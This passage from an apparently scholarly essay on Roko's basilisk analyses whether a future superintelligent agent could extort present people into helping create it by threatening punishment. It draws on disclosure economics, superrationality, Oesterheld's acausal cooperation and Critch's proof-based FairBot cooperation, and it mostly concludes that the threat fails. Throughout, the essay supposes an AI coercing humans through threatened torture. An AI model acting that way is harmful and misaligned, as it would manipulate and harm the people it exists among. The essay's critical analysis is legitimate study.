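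They argue that even if powerful agents developed norms against extortion, those norms might not protect humans. Humans have norms for dealing with one another but exclude animals from most of them, and superintelligent agents might exclude humans in the same way. Friendly agents that objected might be too few or too far away to intervene. These writers also point out that people who reject the basilisk disagree about why it fails, and they conclude that even a small chance of extreme torture is enough reason to comply.

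The point about norms is fair, since nobody knows how such agents would treat humans. But people being disturbed doesn't show that Bob's real policy affects them, because they would be just as disturbed if he were bluffing. Punishing people in fewer worlds doesn't help him much either. If he does it in one world in a thousand, he uses a thousandth of the resources, but Alice is also a thousandth as likely to be punished. If she doesn't notice the reduction, he could punish nobody.

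Disagreement about why an argument fails is also weak evidence that it succeeds, since one false step is enough to make it fail. The critics are right that none of the objections is a proof. But the claim that a tiny probability of terrible suffering should outweigh everything else is Pascal's mugging again.

### Obstacles that perfect records would leave in place

| Obstacle | What would remove it | Would perfect records of Alice's choices help Bob? |
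|---|---|---|
| Bob doesn't know what Alice did | Good evidence of her choice | Yes |
| Punishment can't change the past | Bob follows a theory such as FDT, or wants revenge | No |
| Alice can't tell a threat from a bluff | She learns how Bob really decides | No |
| Alice would refuse anyway | Punishment is so cheap that Bob doesn't care | No, unless they also showed how she responds to threats |
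| Other agents may want the opposite | Alice learns which agents are likely to exist | No |

Some of these obstacles are more reliable than others. The objection from CDT fails if Bob's designers gave him a different decision theory. Refusing threats protects Alice only from an agent that can tell her apart from people who would give in, and conflicting demands protect her only if they are about equally probable.

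The bluff argument depends much less on what Bob is like, as long as he acts on his incentives and doesn't enjoy cruelty. It would be just as strong if he came into existence next year and had Alice's bank statements, because it rests on her lack of knowledge about him. It would be weaker if people could inspect an agent's decision procedure in advance and verify that it would punish them. Alice can do this in the original example because she has Bob's source code, but nobody has the source code of an agent that hasn't been designed yet.

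## Which threats and trades need no record of individual choices?

Helpers have a reason to prove to Bob that they helped, because he might otherwise punish them by mistake. If they can leave proof that lasts until he arrives, he can punish everyone who left none, without needing a record of anyone's refusal.

### When silence gives people away

Two economists showed independently that silence can reveal what a person wants to hide. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a merchant who sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know he has counted the apples. He can't lie about the number, since anyone can count the apples after the sale, but he can be vague or say nothing.

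If a seller says his box holds "at least six" items, a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she should conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to give the exact number, even if he is the only seller and will never see the buyer again.

Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can show or conceal evidence about his product but can't falsify it. If showing evidence costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is concealing some, she assumes the worst about whatever he conceals, so he shows her all of it.

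The same reasoning could apply to donors. If Alice gave 60% of her disposable income, she would rather prove it than have Bob assume she gave nothing. Let g be the probability that a helper's proof survives and convinces Bob, and z the probability that a refuser gets a forgery past him. As with missing ledger entries, he can punish everyone without a convincing proof, but forgery now reduces t − f from g to g − z. If making the proof costs Alice e dollars, helping is worthwhile when

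q(g − z)L > c + e.

With the usual stakes, q = 0.01, no forgeries and a 50% chance that her proof works, the left side is $5,000. She does better by helping if the proof costs less than $4,000.

### Why Alice's silence proves less than the seller's

Hotz and Xiao point out that Grossman's and Milgrom's results require a way to verify, at negligible cost, what people disclose. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that laws against fraud must be strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Bob's situation doesn't meet either condition very well.

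Grossman's buyers also know that the seller has counted his apples, whereas most people have never heard of Bob. Suppose that 10,000 people in a population of a million know about his demand, 1,000 of them help, and half of their proofs survive. Bob finds 500 proofs and 999,500 silent people. Of the silent people, 990,000 never heard of him, 500 are helpers whose proofs were lost, and only 9,000 refused. To punish all the refusers, he would have to punish everyone who is silent, or about 111 people for each refuser.

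People who know about the threat still have a reason to help, since t − f is 0.5 for them. But the policy is extremely wasteful, and Bob may prefer to punish only the silent people he can show had heard of him. If evidence that they had heard of him survives for 40% of the people who knew, t is 0.4, f is 0.2, and t − f falls to 0.2.

Refusers can weaken the threat further by hiding what they knew. If this lowers t from 0.4 to 0.1 and helpers hide nothing, f is still 0.2. Bob then punishes helpers twice as often as refusers, so Alice is safer if she refuses and keeps quiet. Bob could fix this by punishing people about whom he finds nothing, but nearly all of them would never have heard of him.

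Unlike Milgrom's buyer, who can tell when the salesman is concealing something, Bob can't tell whether Alice concealed her proof, lost it or never had one. Some donors also prefer to give anonymously.

Alice could also forge proof of her donation. A buyer can catch a dishonest apple seller by opening the box, but Bob can't go back and watch Alice donate. If genuine proofs convince him 50% of the time and forgeries 45% of the time, the difference, t − f, is only 0.05, which is too small when q = 0.01.

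Alice also doesn't know what Bob would accept as proof, and he can't tell her because he doesn't exist yet. She would have to guess which kind of document he would trust, where he would look for it and which projects he would count as help. If her proof has a 50% chance of surviving and a 10% chance of being the right kind, g is 0.05, and the threat fails again.

### Rewards are easier to administer than punishments

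If Bob rewards helpers instead of punishing refusers, helpers have a reason to preserve their evidence and refusers have nothing to hide. In the example with a million people, he would reward the 500 who left proof and ignore everyone else. He wouldn't need to know who had heard of him, and his only mistake would be failing to reward another 500 helpers, who left no proof. Under the threat, with the same evidence, he would punish 990,500 people who had not refused.

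A threat of punishment gives refusers a reason to hide evidence. If Bob assumes that silent people refused, hiding the refusal won't help them, but hiding that they knew about him might. Promises and threats both give people a reason to forge proof that they helped.

A promise isn't automatically more credible than a threat. Once Alice has helped, Bob could keep the reward, just as he could save the resources needed to punish her if she had refused. She may also be dead by then, so he would have to offer something she cared about during her life, such as help for her descendants or for a cause. But a promise could influence people who refuse all threats, since they can still accept a fair trade.

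### Punishing everyone for a late arrival

Bob doesn't need an archive to know when he came into existence. He could choose a date and punish everybody in Alice's generation if he arrived after it. His treatment of Alice would then depend on what everyone did together, and he wouldn't need to know what she did.

Her choice still matters a little, because her donation might affect when Bob arrives. Suppose it reduces the probability that he arrives late by one in a million. Bob punishes her if he is late, whether or not she helped. So t is the probability that he is late if she refused, f is the probability that he is late if she helped, and t − f is 0.000001.

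At q = 0.01, refusing would cost Alice $10,000 on average if the agent knew exactly what she had done. Under the collective policy, refusing costs her one cent on average. Even if she were certain that Bob would exist and carry out the policy, refusing would cost her only $1, while donating costs $1,000. At q = 0.01, Bob would need a penalty 100,000 times as severe to give her a reason to donate, which brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

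The policy would put more pressure on someone whose help was likely to be decisive. If one donor had a 10% chance of determining whether Bob arrived on time, t − f would be 0.1 for her. But a donation that important would probably leave plenty of ordinary evidence.

Bob would also have to allow for luck. In an example from Milgrom, an employer can see a venture's profit but not how hard the employee worked. Effort adds between 0 and 0.9 to the profit, and luck adds either 0 or 1. A profit of 1 means the employee did nothing and was lucky, while a profit of 0.1 means he made some effort, so the employer may sensibly pay him less for the larger profit. Similarly, an unexpected invention might bring Bob into existence early even though almost nobody had helped.

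The calculation changes if Alice's choice is linked to other people's. Suppose she thinks that 100,000 other potential donors will decide as she does, and that each donation has the same small effect on the date. Then t − f is about 0.1, and the threat can work at q = 0.01 without any record of individuals. She should ignore the link under CDT, but it can affect her decision under EDT or FDT, as a link to simulated copies could.

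So many people are unlikely to reason about this threat in the same way. Only 331 respondents to the 2016 LessWrong survey reported any anxiety about the basilisk. If 100,000 people did reason alike, they could also all refuse, and Bob would gain nothing from threatening them.

### Cooperating without checking

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term "superrationality" in 1983 for cooperation between people whose decisions are linked in this way. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) illustrates it with a version of a game that Hofstadter played with friends and colleagues. Twenty people must each answer C or D without communicating. Anyone who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5.

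Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D. But each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D. The letter tells the players that they think alike about such problems. If Alice answering C raises the probability that each of the others does so by d, she can expect an extra 38d dollars from them. She gives up $5, so cooperating is worthwhile if d is greater than about 0.13.

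For two players, Oesterheld gives the general condition

[P(C | C) − P(C | D)] × b > c,

where b is the benefit of the other player's cooperation, c is the cost of one's own, and P(C | D), for example, is the probability that the other player cooperates given that one defects. If the two players make the same choice 80% of the time, the difference in brackets is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so b must be more than 5/3 of c.

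This has the same form as the condition for Bob's threat, but t − f depends on what Bob finds out about Alice. The difference here depends only on how similar the players are, so nobody has to see anyone else's answer.

Oesterheld applies this idea to civilizations so far apart that they can never exchange a signal. Suppose we care only about reducing suffering, and have already eliminated nearly all of it nearby. We can keep reducing it and gain 1 unit of what we value, or create something that other civilizations value at 100 units, such as a happy society that produces interesting art. If distant civilizations with other goals face similar choices and reason as we do, our generosity is evidence that they will be generous too.

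Our decision can matter even if it is only weakly linked to each civilization's decision, as long as there are enough civilizations. If our cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more of them to do so. Oesterheld says this differs from Pascal's mugging because the agents' decisions are mostly independent, which makes a large benefit likely. It would be more like Pascal's mugging if we had a small chance of influencing all of them and a large chance of influencing none.

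Cooperation of this kind also doesn't require that the agents we help can help us. An advanced civilization can help a primitive one because doing so is evidence that civilizations more advanced than itself will help it. And nobody gains by pretending to cooperate, since similar agents would then probably pretend too. Ordinary cooperation, by contrast, often depends on rewarding or punishing people for what they are seen to do, which gives them a reason to care about appearances.

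### How knowledge can prevent cooperation

Records can even make this kind of cooperation harder. In another of Oesterheld's examples, Alice takes a postcard marked C to the post office. The postal worker, who predicts answers almost perfectly, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will choose D. She can now learn almost nothing new about their choices from her own, so she has no reason to give up the $5. If he tells everyone his predictions, nearly everybody defects, and they all end up worse off than if he had said nothing. Even if he predicted that the others would all cooperate, each player would do better to defect.

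Oesterheld's remedy is for players to commit to cooperating before they hear the prediction, or to follow an updateless theory, which has the same effect. Without such a commitment or theory, a later agent that already knows what Alice did can't treat its own choice as evidence about hers. A perfect archive would help Bob punish her but would remove this reason for him to cooperate with her.

### Objections to large-universe cooperation

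The proposal depends on rejecting causal decision theory (CDT), at least for this purpose. A CDT agent who expects someone to copy it tomorrow may commit today to cooperating, because the commitment will cause its copies to cooperate. It has no such reason to cooperate with civilizations that arose independently of it.

The links between agents may also be too weak or too narrow. If Alice's decisions are linked only to those of agents nearly identical to her, those agents probably share her goals already and have little to trade with her. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory. But he accepts that the links are usually too weak for the argument to matter much between people on Earth, where we generally have better evidence about what others will do.

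Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what Alice does. Oesterheld thinks such agents are rare, and their number is limited. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

It is harder to know what distant agents want. Cooperation requires that they care about what happens in our part of the universe, and that we can work out their goals and help advance them. Even supporters of the idea are unsure which actions would count as cooperating when every civilization has different options. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on the subject lists work up to 2025 but states that the subject is not currently one of the organization's research priorities.

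### Programs that prove things about each other

Agents can also cooperate on the basis of proofs about how they make decisions. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a one-off prisoner's dilemma between computer programs that can read each other's source code. A simple program might cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, but it would then defect against a copy that differed only by an added comment.

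Critch's more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof of up to k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. One might instead expect both to search up to the limit and then defect, because each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Critch reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

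The two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem. If we can prove that a proof of some statement p would make p true, then we can prove p. Let p be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. Their code guarantees that if p has a short enough proof, they will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. By the theorem, p is therefore provable.

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so Critch proved a version for programs that can search only a limited number of characters. He also showed that two quite different programs will cooperate if their search limits are large enough and each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. An opponent that defects can't exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that the opponent will cooperate.

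Critch has since argued that acausal agreements would rely mainly on arguments and proofs of this kind. A proof like FairBot's can avoid the regress often imagined in discussions of acausal trade, in which one civilization simulates another, which simulates the first, and so on. He also expects civilizations to put more effort into working out norms that many of them could accept than into trading with particular partners. He calls this "acausal normalcy" and thinks the norms would be fairly familiar, such as asking for consent before crossing someone else's boundaries.

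Critch's theorem doesn't establish this larger claim, because it concerns programs with access to each other's code, and distant civilizations would have to reason about one another in much more general terms. He doesn't expect artificial agents to discover and follow such norms automatically. One reader objected that an agent that knew it was more powerful than all others might have no interest in agreeing to them.

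### Why Alice's choice still matters to the threat

Large-universe cooperation and proof-based agreements can work even if every record of what individuals did is lost. The parties rely on knowing how a certain kind of agent reasons, which they may be able to work out from general principles. Promised rewards can still work if most records are lost, as long as helpers preserve their own.

Bob can't use these forms of trade to threaten Alice individually. A general theory of how people reason would be the same whether she helped or refused, so if he based her treatment on it, t − f would be 0. To prove something about Alice in particular, he would need an accurate description of how she made decisions. That description would be much harder to recover than a bank record, because her decisions depended on the state of her brain.

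Bob still needs evidence of her choice, or she gains nothing by helping. This is true even if her reasoning about agents like him creates a strong link between his willingness to punish and her willingness to help.

The link between similar agents may also give him a reason to leave her alone. Oesterheld imagines the leader of an advanced civilization whose advisers recommend destroying a weaker one for its resources. No civilization knows which is the most powerful, so if the leader spares the weaker one, that is evidence that stronger ones will spare his. Similarly, if Bob thought that more powerful agents might exist and that they reasoned as he did, punishing people who couldn't defend themselves would give him more reason to expect those agents to punish him.
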